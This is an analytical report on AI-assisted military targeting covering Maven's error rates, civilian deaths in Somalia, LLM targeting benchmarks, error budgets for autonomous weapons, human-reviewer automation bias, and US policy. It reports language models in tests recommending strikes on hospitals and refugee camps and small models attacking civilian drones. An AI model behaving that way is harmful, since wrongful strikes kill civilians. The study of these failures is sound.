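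In 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and the Maven software about 60 percent, so Maven made about two and a half times as many mistakes. These figures measure only recognition, such as whether an object is a tank. They do not cover mistakes like those in Kabul and Minab, where the attackers correctly recognised the car and the building but were wrong about what they were used for.

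Maven has changed a lot since then, so the comparison doesn't describe the system US forces used in Iran. More recent public figures are about speed. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that large language models raised the number of targets Maven can process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them is eroding. One officer described his part to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson told NPR (2026) that she had heard the claim that users can keep the errors well under control, and said this needs continual testing.

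A faster system can kill more people by mistake even if it is more accurate. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 4 to 2 percent, and the military then strikes 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, the number of wrong targets rises from 40 to 100. Supporters and critics of the software could therefore both cite accurate figures to support their case.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

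In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the first attempt to look for such an effect in a real campaign. It uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle air base in Somalia. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts, and the last row of the table follows from them.

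| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but there were also 2.4 times as many strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

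The change per strike, between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31), is weak evidence. Even if nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a few attacks can make up most of the total. In Yemen in 2025, two US strikes killed more than 140 civilians, a toll the Pentagon has since accepted, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

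The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the "near certainty" standard for strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The military also came to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both. Some of the period before Maven also fell under the looser rules, so the two periods don't match the old and new policies exactly.

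It isn't clear how much the troops used Maven. The military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, and according to Manson, the operators at first unplugged it. If the troops carried out many of the 153 strikes without looking at its output, the software can't have caused the harm in those strikes.

On the other hand, subtracting the effect of the additional strikes could hide part of Maven's effect. The project was meant to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, it led to some of the 89 extra strikes and the deaths in them. The comparison can't separate those strikes from the ones that followed from the new rules.

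The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the sequence of events, but Shabibi does not claim that the software caused the rise. He makes a more modest argument, which holds up, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which joined the project after Google left, replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

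Shabibi also describes one attack in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat is right, the detection would still count as a success in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle on the road.

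### Tests of language models

Researchers have also begun to test large language models on targeting decisions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. The scenarios involve dilemmas such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. The study measured how often a model's recommendation complied with the applicable law.

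Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 92 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85. Three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 percent, and sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals without noting that they were protected. Compressing the small models further, to save memory and time, made them much worse, and the weakest model's score fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. An autonomous weapon may have to run a small model on board if the enemy jams its radio link to a larger computer.

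Of the violations, 38 percent were uses of disproportionate force, 27 percent were attacks on protected sites and 19 percent were indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Most of these are errors of judgement about a scene that the text describes correctly. A real system would also make errors about what is in the scene.

The scores also depend on how the answers were judged. Three of the nine language models under test also served as judges, using checklists written by military lawyers. Some models refused to answer many of the scenarios (18 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro), and the researchers treated refusals separately. The tests date from January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

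Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had older models run 90 simulated wars. In each one, the same model controlled all six imaginary countries, which took turns choosing from a list of 30 actions. Five of the actions were attacks on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one of these in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth.

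These shares are per war, so the rates per choice are much lower. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 attacks on civilian targets per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of its choices, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9, or about 0.4 percent. The list named the targets, so these attacks were not errors of identification. A person who ordered an attack on a refugee camp under these conditions would be committing a war crime.

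Recognising a target from a picture is closer to what an autonomous weapon has to do. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models that directed a team of simulated robots against intruding drones. Each contact had a 70 percent chance of being a hostile drone and was otherwise a bird or a civilian drone. The models saw one still image of each contact. Over 240 games, each model sent a robot after a bird at most once, but after civilian drones dozens of times or more.

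Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest count, with 134 attacks on civilian drones in 80 games that should have contained only about 30 such drones. The model issued new orders every three or five seconds, so it must have attacked some drones repeatedly, and 134 is not the number of separate drones it wrongly targeted. The contrast with the birds is more informative, because the models made mistakes only with civilian objects that resemble military ones. A test full of easy decoys like birds would have made them look nearly perfect.

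### Which figures can be compared

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 17 percent, Khan | Incidents with a wrong target | Incidents that harmed civilians |
| About half, CNA | Casualties from wrong targets | US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan |
| One in five, Khan and Gopal | Strikes with civilian deaths | All strikes found in three areas |
| 10 percent, Lavender | Wrong people | People the system marked |
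| 84 and 60 percent, Maven | Objects correctly identified | Objects in a test |
| 1 in 7 and 1 in 5, Shabibi | Strikes with civilian deaths or injuries | Alleged US strikes in Somalia |
| 25 and 79, Shabibi | Civilian deaths | A total, not a rate |
| 31 to 92 percent, Li and colleagues | Lawful recommendations | Legal constraints in written scenarios |

Only the 2024 Maven test compared people and software on the same task, and the people did better. Lavender's 10 percent is a share of names on a list, while Khan's 17 percent is a share of strikes that had already gone wrong, so the two figures don't show that the software is better than American analysts.

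In 2018 CNA proposed a fairer comparison, in which states would measure how often autonomous weapons and other weapons attack people or objects by mistake. If the autonomous weapon's rate is lower, using it might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires. The comparison should include mistakes that broke no rule. CNA cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars but were never at fault. The self-driving cars obeyed the traffic rules but failed to anticipate bad drivers. A count of unlawful attacks would similarly omit the Kabul strike, in which the inspector general found no violation of the law.

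The two weapons would also need similar missions. A drone that attacks only tanks on an empty front will have a lower error rate than an aircrew hunting for snipers in Mosul, even if the aircrew is better at identifying targets. And investigators would have to examine a random sample of strikes by each weapon, including those that nobody complained about.

The data on human targeting errors, which any comparison with AI-assisted targeting needs, are getting worse. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command counts at least 104 air strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, a record, but that in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

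## Setting an error budget for an autonomous weapon

Nobody has a trustworthy human error rate to copy, so whoever approves an autonomous weapon has to choose a tolerated rate on other grounds and then show that the weapon meets it. The error budget below starts from an invented ceiling of one wrongful engagement per 1,000. It covers only mistaken attacks and excludes bystander deaths that a commander foresaw and accepted.

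### Dividing one error in 1,000

| Source of error | Share per 1,000 engagements | An example from earlier sections | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 0.5 | The aid worker's car in Kabul | 6,000 |
| Undetected civilians | 0.3 | The families in the Mosul house | 10,000 |
| Stale data | 0.1 | The school in Minab | 30,000 |
| Weapon failure | 0.1 | A bomb with a broken fin | 30,000 |
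| Total | 1.0 | | |

A planner can add the shares even if the errors tend to occur together. An attack that goes wrong in two ways is counted twice, so the true total cannot exceed the sum.

The budget could be split differently. Engineers usually give the largest share to the stage that is hardest to improve, which for a weapon is probably identification. A planner who based the split on the strike sites Khan visited might swap the top two rows, because undetected civilians were the more common problem there.

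To judge whether the shares are achievable, the planner has to compare them with how often each problem arises before any safeguard. The Minab example assumed 20 wrong labels per 1,000 targets. To reduce that to 0.1, checks would have to catch 99.5 percent of them, but the check in that example caught only 80 percent. In the small-drone example, an uncounted pedestrian was within reach in one strike out of 50, so the weapon would have to notice and avoid 98.5 percent of these pedestrians. The share for weapon failure is easier to meet. If one munition in 100 goes astray, and one stray munition in 100 lands where it hurts civilians, the result is exactly 0.1 per 1,000.

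Misidentification gets the largest share of the error budget but may still be the hardest error to keep within its share. In the earlier search area, 10 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile. For every nine hostile vehicles it attacks there, the weapon may attack an average of only 0.0045 civilian ones, so it can mistake no more than about one civilian vehicle in 220,000 for a target. The weapon in that example mistook one in 100. On the stretch of front where half the vehicles were hostile, the same budget would allow one mistake per 2,200 civilian vehicles, a rate about 100 times higher. Because the budget is an average over all attacks, the weapon also needs a minimum level of certainty for each one.

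### How many trials it takes to support the claim

Suppose a weapon misidentifies its target in a fraction *q* of engagements. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.0005 and *n* = 6,000, this is about 5 percent. Testers who see 6,000 trials without an error can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.0005, because a worse weapon would have passed at most one time in 20. The shortcut is

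*n* ≈ 3 / *q*,

where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. It gives the last column of the table. It also shows how little a small test can support. A flawless result on 300 names, roughly the size of the check reported for Lavender, would have supported an error rate of 1 percent and nothing better.

To have a good chance of passing this test, a weapon needs an error rate well below the budget. A weapon whose true error rate is exactly 0.0005 would fail 19 times out of 20, and one with a fifth of that rate would have only a 55 percent chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, it could make no more than about one error in 57,000 engagements. Testers could instead allow one error in about 9,500 trials, or two in about 12,600, but they would have to decide this in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the test no longer provides 95 percent confidence.

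A trial here is a decision to attack, so vehicles that the weapon correctly ignores don't count. A weapon that attacks nine of every 1,000 vehicles it sees would have to look at about 670,000 to make 6,000 such decisions. Testers can fly the software over real terrain without a warhead and record what it would have attacked, provided they know what each object really was.

Testing the whole chain at once would take about 3,000 error-free engagements to support the ceiling of one in 1,000, compared with 76,000 if each stage has its own trials. But testers know what every building on their range is, and there are no unseen civilians inside, so two of the four kinds of error would hardly ever occur. Simulators can supply millions of extra trials and are good at exposing faults, but they contain only the situations their programmers thought of, which would not have included Ahmadi's water jugs.

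### When the errors are not independent

The figure of 6,000 holds only if the trials are independent. Suppose the testers use 200 scenes and film each from 30 angles. If the software's errors within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5. The 6,000 trials then provide as much evidence as about 390 independent ones and support an error rate of 0.8 percent, about 15 times the budgeted share.

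Correlation matters even more in use, because every copy of a model has the same blind spots. If 10,000 human crews each make one attack, and their errors are independent and average 0.5 per 1,000 attacks, about five attacks will hit the wrong target. More than ten will do so in only about one such campaign in 70. If 10,000 drones instead all run the same model, which always mistakes one make of water tanker for a launcher, the average over many wars may still be five. But most places have no such tankers, and in a town whose water company owns 40, the drones may destroy them all in an afternoon. A human crew that hit a tanker would probably warn the others. The drones need a way to receive such a warning, and a limit on how many can attack before somebody checks the first results.

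A second check also helps less when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. If two classifiers each err 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04 percent of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 1 percent of cases, or about 25 times as often. Giving the classifiers different sensors and training data can lower the correlation.

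People have this problem too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts put the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The three reports were probably no more independent of one another than the suspicious acts in Kabul.

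### An enemy who adapts and a war that moves

An error rate measured in tests covers only the situations the testers chose, and an enemy will look for others in which the weapon fails. He can disguise launchers as bread vans. The weapon will then miss those targets, but this harms no civilians. If engineers respond by retraining the software to attack bread vans that show faint signs of a launcher, it will also attack real bread vans that show the same signs. An enemy who wants to embarrass the attacker could also put pipes on civilian trucks so that the weapon mistakes them for launchers.

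Retraining also makes the old tests less relevant, because the new version may have errors that the old one didn't. If a test team can run 500 realistic trials a day, 6,000 trials take 12 days. If the enemy changed his camouflage every week, the military would always be using either a version that nobody had finished testing or one that the enemy had learned to fool.

The error rate can change when the fighting moves, even if the enemy does nothing to cause errors. Suppose the weapon makes 0.2 errors per 1,000 attacks in open country and 3.2 per 1,000 in towns. If testers hold nine-tenths of the trials in open country, the average is 0.5 per 1,000 and the weapon just meets its share of the error budget. If the front then reaches the suburbs and 60 percent of attacks take place in towns, the average rises to 2 per 1,000, four times the share, with the same software. Separate budgets for open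 country and towns would avoid this, but they would require separate trials.

A fixed error rate allows more wrongful engagements as a force attacks more targets. A force that exactly met the ceiling of one in 1,000 would have made about 13 wrongful engagements against the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. With a million cheap drones, it would make 1,000. The count also doesn't reflect how many people each error kills. The strike on the school in Minab would be one of the 13, and if the other 12 killed three people each, it would account for four-fifths of the deaths. So the budget needs at least two more limits, one on the total number of wrongful engagements and one on the deaths a single engagement could cause. The second could be as simple as keeping large warheads off any weapon that chooses its own targets.

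### What a human reviewer adds

Having a person approve each attack turns the autonomous weapon into a decision-support system, but may not keep errors within the budget. Suppose the software picks a wrong target 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors. The error rate falls to 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent. If the reviewer catches only 20 percent because of haste or trust in the machine, the rate falls only to 1.6 percent. Both rates are far above the budget of 0.05 percent. To meet it, the reviewer would have to catch 97.5 percent of the errors.

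Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for it in students who watched gauges during a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges plainly showed, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with no aid. The aided students also followed some of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

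Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers respond like these volunteers, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by leading them to trust the AI too much.

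The reviewer's job also becomes harder as the software improves. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of the items they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer of software with a 2 percent error rate sees 49 good targets for every bad one. At the budgeted rate, the reviewer would see 1,999 good targets for every bad one, and almost nobody stays alert through that many.

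Mistakes in these experiments couldn't kill anyone, and soldiers might be more careful if they feared killing someone. The Patriot, a largely automated air-defence missile system, suggests that such fear isn't always enough to prevent mistakes. In 2003, Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the crew, with very little time, did not overrule it.

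A military can give each target more review time by assigning more reviewers. At five minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day takes about ten people on eight-hour shifts, and reviewing the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process takes 52. The officer who described his part as "Accept. Accept. Accept." presumably had less than five minutes per target. In September 2026, witnesses testified to Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

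A military could also measure the catch rate instead of assuming it. Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray stream and count how many their screeners find. A targeting staff could do the same with known schools and aid offices labelled as military sites, as long as the system made it impossible to fire at them. With 100 such test cases, the staff would learn the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. It should also give reviewers evidence the software didn't use, such as a recent photograph or a second analyst's notes.

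Long reliance on software may also erode reviewers' skill. A Senate defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that House members want guidelines for software that develops targets or recommends engagements, even if a person makes the final decision.

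### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public edition is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The US Defense Department's policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate". A commander who picks the area, the hours and the class of target, and then activates the weapon, could meet this requirement. The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 edition,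 points out that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the earlier policy. The 2023 edition doesn't use it either.

Three senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three have to approve them again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are in both groups. The officials need to see, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that the weapon will stop or ask an operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review.

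Some weapons don't need it. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and the definition depends on how the military intends to use them. A drone that can choose its own targets can count as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it only for targets that an operator has selected. Officials and commentators still disagree about which weapons count as semi-autonomous, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

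The Department of Defense's testing rules address several of the problems with the budget. Weapons have to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Testers must show that engineers can reprogram the software quickly and that changes haven't damaged safety features. The military must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. These demands are sensible, but thorough retesting delays the use of reprogrammed software, and the department doesn't specify how many trials a new version needs.

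It gives no number for errors either. Weapons must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and tests must provide "sufficient confidence". The research under secretary has to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but no threshold appears to be public. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have been through the review, so outsiders can't work out a threshold from past decisions.

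The department defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", including excessive collateral damage. On a plain reading, this also leaves out a weapon that follows orders to strike a misidentified target. The planners at Minab intended to hit that building and the strike cell in Kabul intended to hit that car, so neither misidentification would have been an unintended engagement if an autonomous weapon had carried out the strikes as ordered. A weapon could therefore pass every test under the directive without anyone examining the share of the error budget for stale data.

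### The rewrite and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the memorandum also directs the military to adopt AI faster and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions.

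Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, no new edition appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has finished one. The House defence bill also instructs the Pentagon to update the directive. The Senate text is more detailed, but the Arms Control Association calls its path uncertain.

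The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to use autonomous weapons in large numbers. Hegseth announced it on 30 September. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

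The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy lose more money than the attacker in each encounter. The passage Vincent quotes includes no goal for accuracy or for limiting civilian harm. Other rules will cover those, but a command that succeeds at this mission will carry out many more engagements, and therefore more wrongful ones.

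### Parity with human forces

Whatever the Pentagon decides, it needs a reason for choosing one tolerated rate over another. The standard that people most often propose is that the weapon should do at least as well as soldiers. The argument has three premises:

1. A wrongful attack is equally bad for its victims whether a person or a machine chose the target.
2. A weapon with an error rate no higher than that of the people it replaces will make no more wrongful attacks than they would have made.
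3. Militaries can measure both rates.

If all three hold, the weapon is acceptable at parity, and refusing to use a better one would lead to more civilian deaths. CNA's proposal to compare the two rates applies in this case. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, arguing that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of the debate, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that robots would do a better job because they don't get hungry or afraid and don't forget their orders.

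The second premise fails if the military attacks more often because the weapon is cheap, or sends the weapon where it would not have sent soldiers. The third fails for now. Even with good data, a force that takes little care would set an easy standard for its machines. The first premise is the strongest, although people who object to any killing by machines reject it.

Parity with human crews is a better test for rejecting weapons than for accepting them. If a weapon makes more mistakes than a competent crew would on the same mission, and the military could have sent the crew, sending the weapon is hard to defend. But a weapon that matches the average soldier may still fall short of the law, which requires every feasible precaution.

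### A fixed ceiling

A ceiling such as one wrongful attack in 1,000 doesn't depend on how well soldiers do. Its supporters need to show that some rate of wrongful attacks is too high even if the alternative is worse, that testers can tell whether a weapon meets the ceiling, and that commanders will stop using a weapon that exceeds it. The Department of Defense accepts the general idea when it speaks of "acceptable levels" and minimum thresholds, but no state appears to have published a figure.

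The sample sizes make the second requirement expensive but possible to meet, at least for tanks and ships. The precedent for the third is discouraging, because it shows that the military can drop a limit it set for itself just when the limit begins to constrain it. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces should use only cluster bombs that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. Late in 2017, with too few replacements available, the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using the old stock.

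Michael Schmitt objects to fixed thresholds because the acceptable risk depends on the value of the target, and his objection also applies here. A commander can address it by treating the ceiling as a minimum standard and requiring a lower error rate when the target is worth less. The worry that people will treat the ceiling as permission is harder to answer. If the ceiling is one error in 1,000 engagements, the deaths from that one error are partly foreseen, at least statistically, and who should answer for them is a separate question.

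Some AI developers reject autonomous weapons on grounds that fit this standard. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons may one day be critical for national defence. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that month, also listed directing autonomous weapons among its red lines. Neither company said what error rate it would accept. Their remarks also don't settle whether the software in a drone that hunts tanks is good enough, because they concern large general-purpose models and the drone may run a much smaller program.

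*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the government's memo, NSPM-11, as urging closer work with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands. A military setting a ceiling on errors would benefit from asking developers for their failure data, because they know their models' weaknesses better than anyone.

### A stricter duty for machines that can wait

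One can also argue that a machine should have to do better than a soldier, because the law requires feasible precautions and more precautions are feasible for a machine. A soldier may die if he waits to be sure that a man is holding a rifle, but a drone lost while waiting can be replaced, so danger to the attacker no longer excuses a hasty decision. Arkin relies on part of this reasoning, since he expects robots to behave better partly because they needn't protect themselves when a target's identity is uncertain.

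Holding fire can greatly reduce errors if the weapon can measure its own uncertainty. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible attacks (2 percent) would be wrong, and the weapon can rank all 1,000 by confidence.

| Attacks the weapon declines | Wrong attacks avoided | Right attacks given up | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 percent |
| The least certain 100 | 15 | 85 | 0.6 percent |
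| The least certain 300 | 19 | 281 | 0.14 percent |

Even after the weapon in this invented example gives up 281 good targets, its error rate is still above the ceiling of one in 1,000, because one wrong target looks exactly like a right one. Abstaining removes only the doubtful cases, so it wouldn't have saved the school in Minab, where the building matched its file.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that waiting endangers only the machine. In Mosul, Iraqi soldiers were under fire from the snipers. In Kabul, if the bomb had been real, delay would have endangered the people at the airport gate. Many small drones can't wait long because their batteries last only minutes. An enemy who learns that a weapon holds fire near a child or a red cross also has a reason to keep one nearby. The Department of Defense rejects the extreme version of this duty, explaining that minimising failures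 does not mean "never engaging targets".

These objections limit the duty but don't refute it. A parked launcher with no missile on it threatens nobody in the next ten minutes, so there is little reason to excuse a machine for an error that another look would have prevented. The military could write the duty into the software by making the required certainty depend on whether anyone is in immediate danger. The weapon would then also have to judge that danger correctly, and it should hold fire or ask a person if it can't.

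### A ban on targeting people

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, as well as any whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and on targets, for example allowing only objects that are military by nature. It also recommended using them only where there are no civilians, under the supervision of people who can intervene and switch them off. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

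Two arguments support this ban. One is that errors are harder to avoid when the target is a person. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but whether a person is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and intends to do. A fighter who is wounded or surrendering is protected, and so is a farmer with a rifle who takes no part in the fighting. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The other argument is that having a machine decide that someone should die violates human dignity, however rarely the machine is mistaken, so no error budget can resolve this objection.

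A critic can reply that the argument from error holds only while software is worse than soldiers at reading people. Ramos thinks it always will be in close combat, because AI computes and does not judge. His own story makes this less convincing, since he had trained people, good communications and air support, and still got it wrong. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. It is clearer that nobody has shown, through thousands of realistic trials, that a machine can tell a surrendering fighter from one reaching for his gun.

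The ban would also fail to prevent many wrongful deaths. In Kunduz, Kabul and Minab, the attackers aimed at a building or a vehicle, and people died inside or beside it. The Red Cross's other limits would protect people better in such cases. A white Corolla is not military by nature, so an autonomous weapon would not have been allowed to target it. A naval headquarters arguably is military by nature, so a weapon could still have been allowed to attack the Minab school because of its old label, unless the rules also required confirmation that no civilians were there.

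Ramos would instead decide by location, because he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor, but not in ground combat among civilians. US policy already leans slightly toward the Red Cross's position, since its exemption for defensive weapons covers only those that attack objects. The Department of Defense relies on the senior review for everything else, including weapons that target people.

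### The UN talks of November 2026

States have discussed these standards for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. Before the meeting in Geneva this November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules.

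They did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop any decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for opposing stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could take a more negative view of it.

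Most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

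## Who answers when an autonomous strike kills the wrong people

A weapon that stayed within the limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000 would still kill civilians by mistake, and their families would want to know who was responsible. When people make such mistakes today, responsibility depends mainly on what the attackers believed and whether they had good reason to believe it.

### When a mistake excuses an attacker

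A gunner who fires on a school bus because he thinks it is a rocket launcher has made a mistake of fact, an error about the situation rather than the law. Courts judge him on what he knew at the time. In 1948 a Nuremberg tribunal applied this rule to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the far north of Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him of that charge because the danger had seemed real to him, though they convicted him of other crimes.

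Yale law professor Oona Hathaway and journalist Azmat Khan discuss the limits of this excuse in *Mistakes in War*. They draw on the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who separates reasonable mistakes from honest but unreasonable ones. Both his examples come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot bombed a railway bridge without knowing that a train was about to cross it, and a crew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The crew's mistake was also honest, but Milanovic thinks it was probably unreasonable because there were plenty of ways to check the building. An unreasonable mistake breaches the duty to take feasible precautions, while a reasonable one seems to breach no rule.

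The bridge strike also shows that an excuse for one bomb may not cover another dropped soon after. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and dropped a second bomb, which hit the train again. Ten people died. Investigators at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to pursue the case.

Whether a mistake is reasonable depends partly on the enemy. JINSA's *This is what happens when the basic rules of war are ignored*, a commentary on an Israeli attack, argues that fighters who hide among civilians cause many mistakes that are reasonable in the circumstances, and that there should be accountability for the unreasonable ones. This standard is fair to a soldier who faces fighters in civilian clothes, but it does not excuse Minab, where the school had a website and pink and blue walls.

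Albergotti reports that the reviewers at Minab, working from outdated information, had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Each reviewer's mistake may have been reasonable, even though the military as a whole had the information to avoid it. Because the excuse of reasonable mistake applies to each person's belief separately, it works best for large organisations whose members each hold only part of the information.

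### What happened after Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

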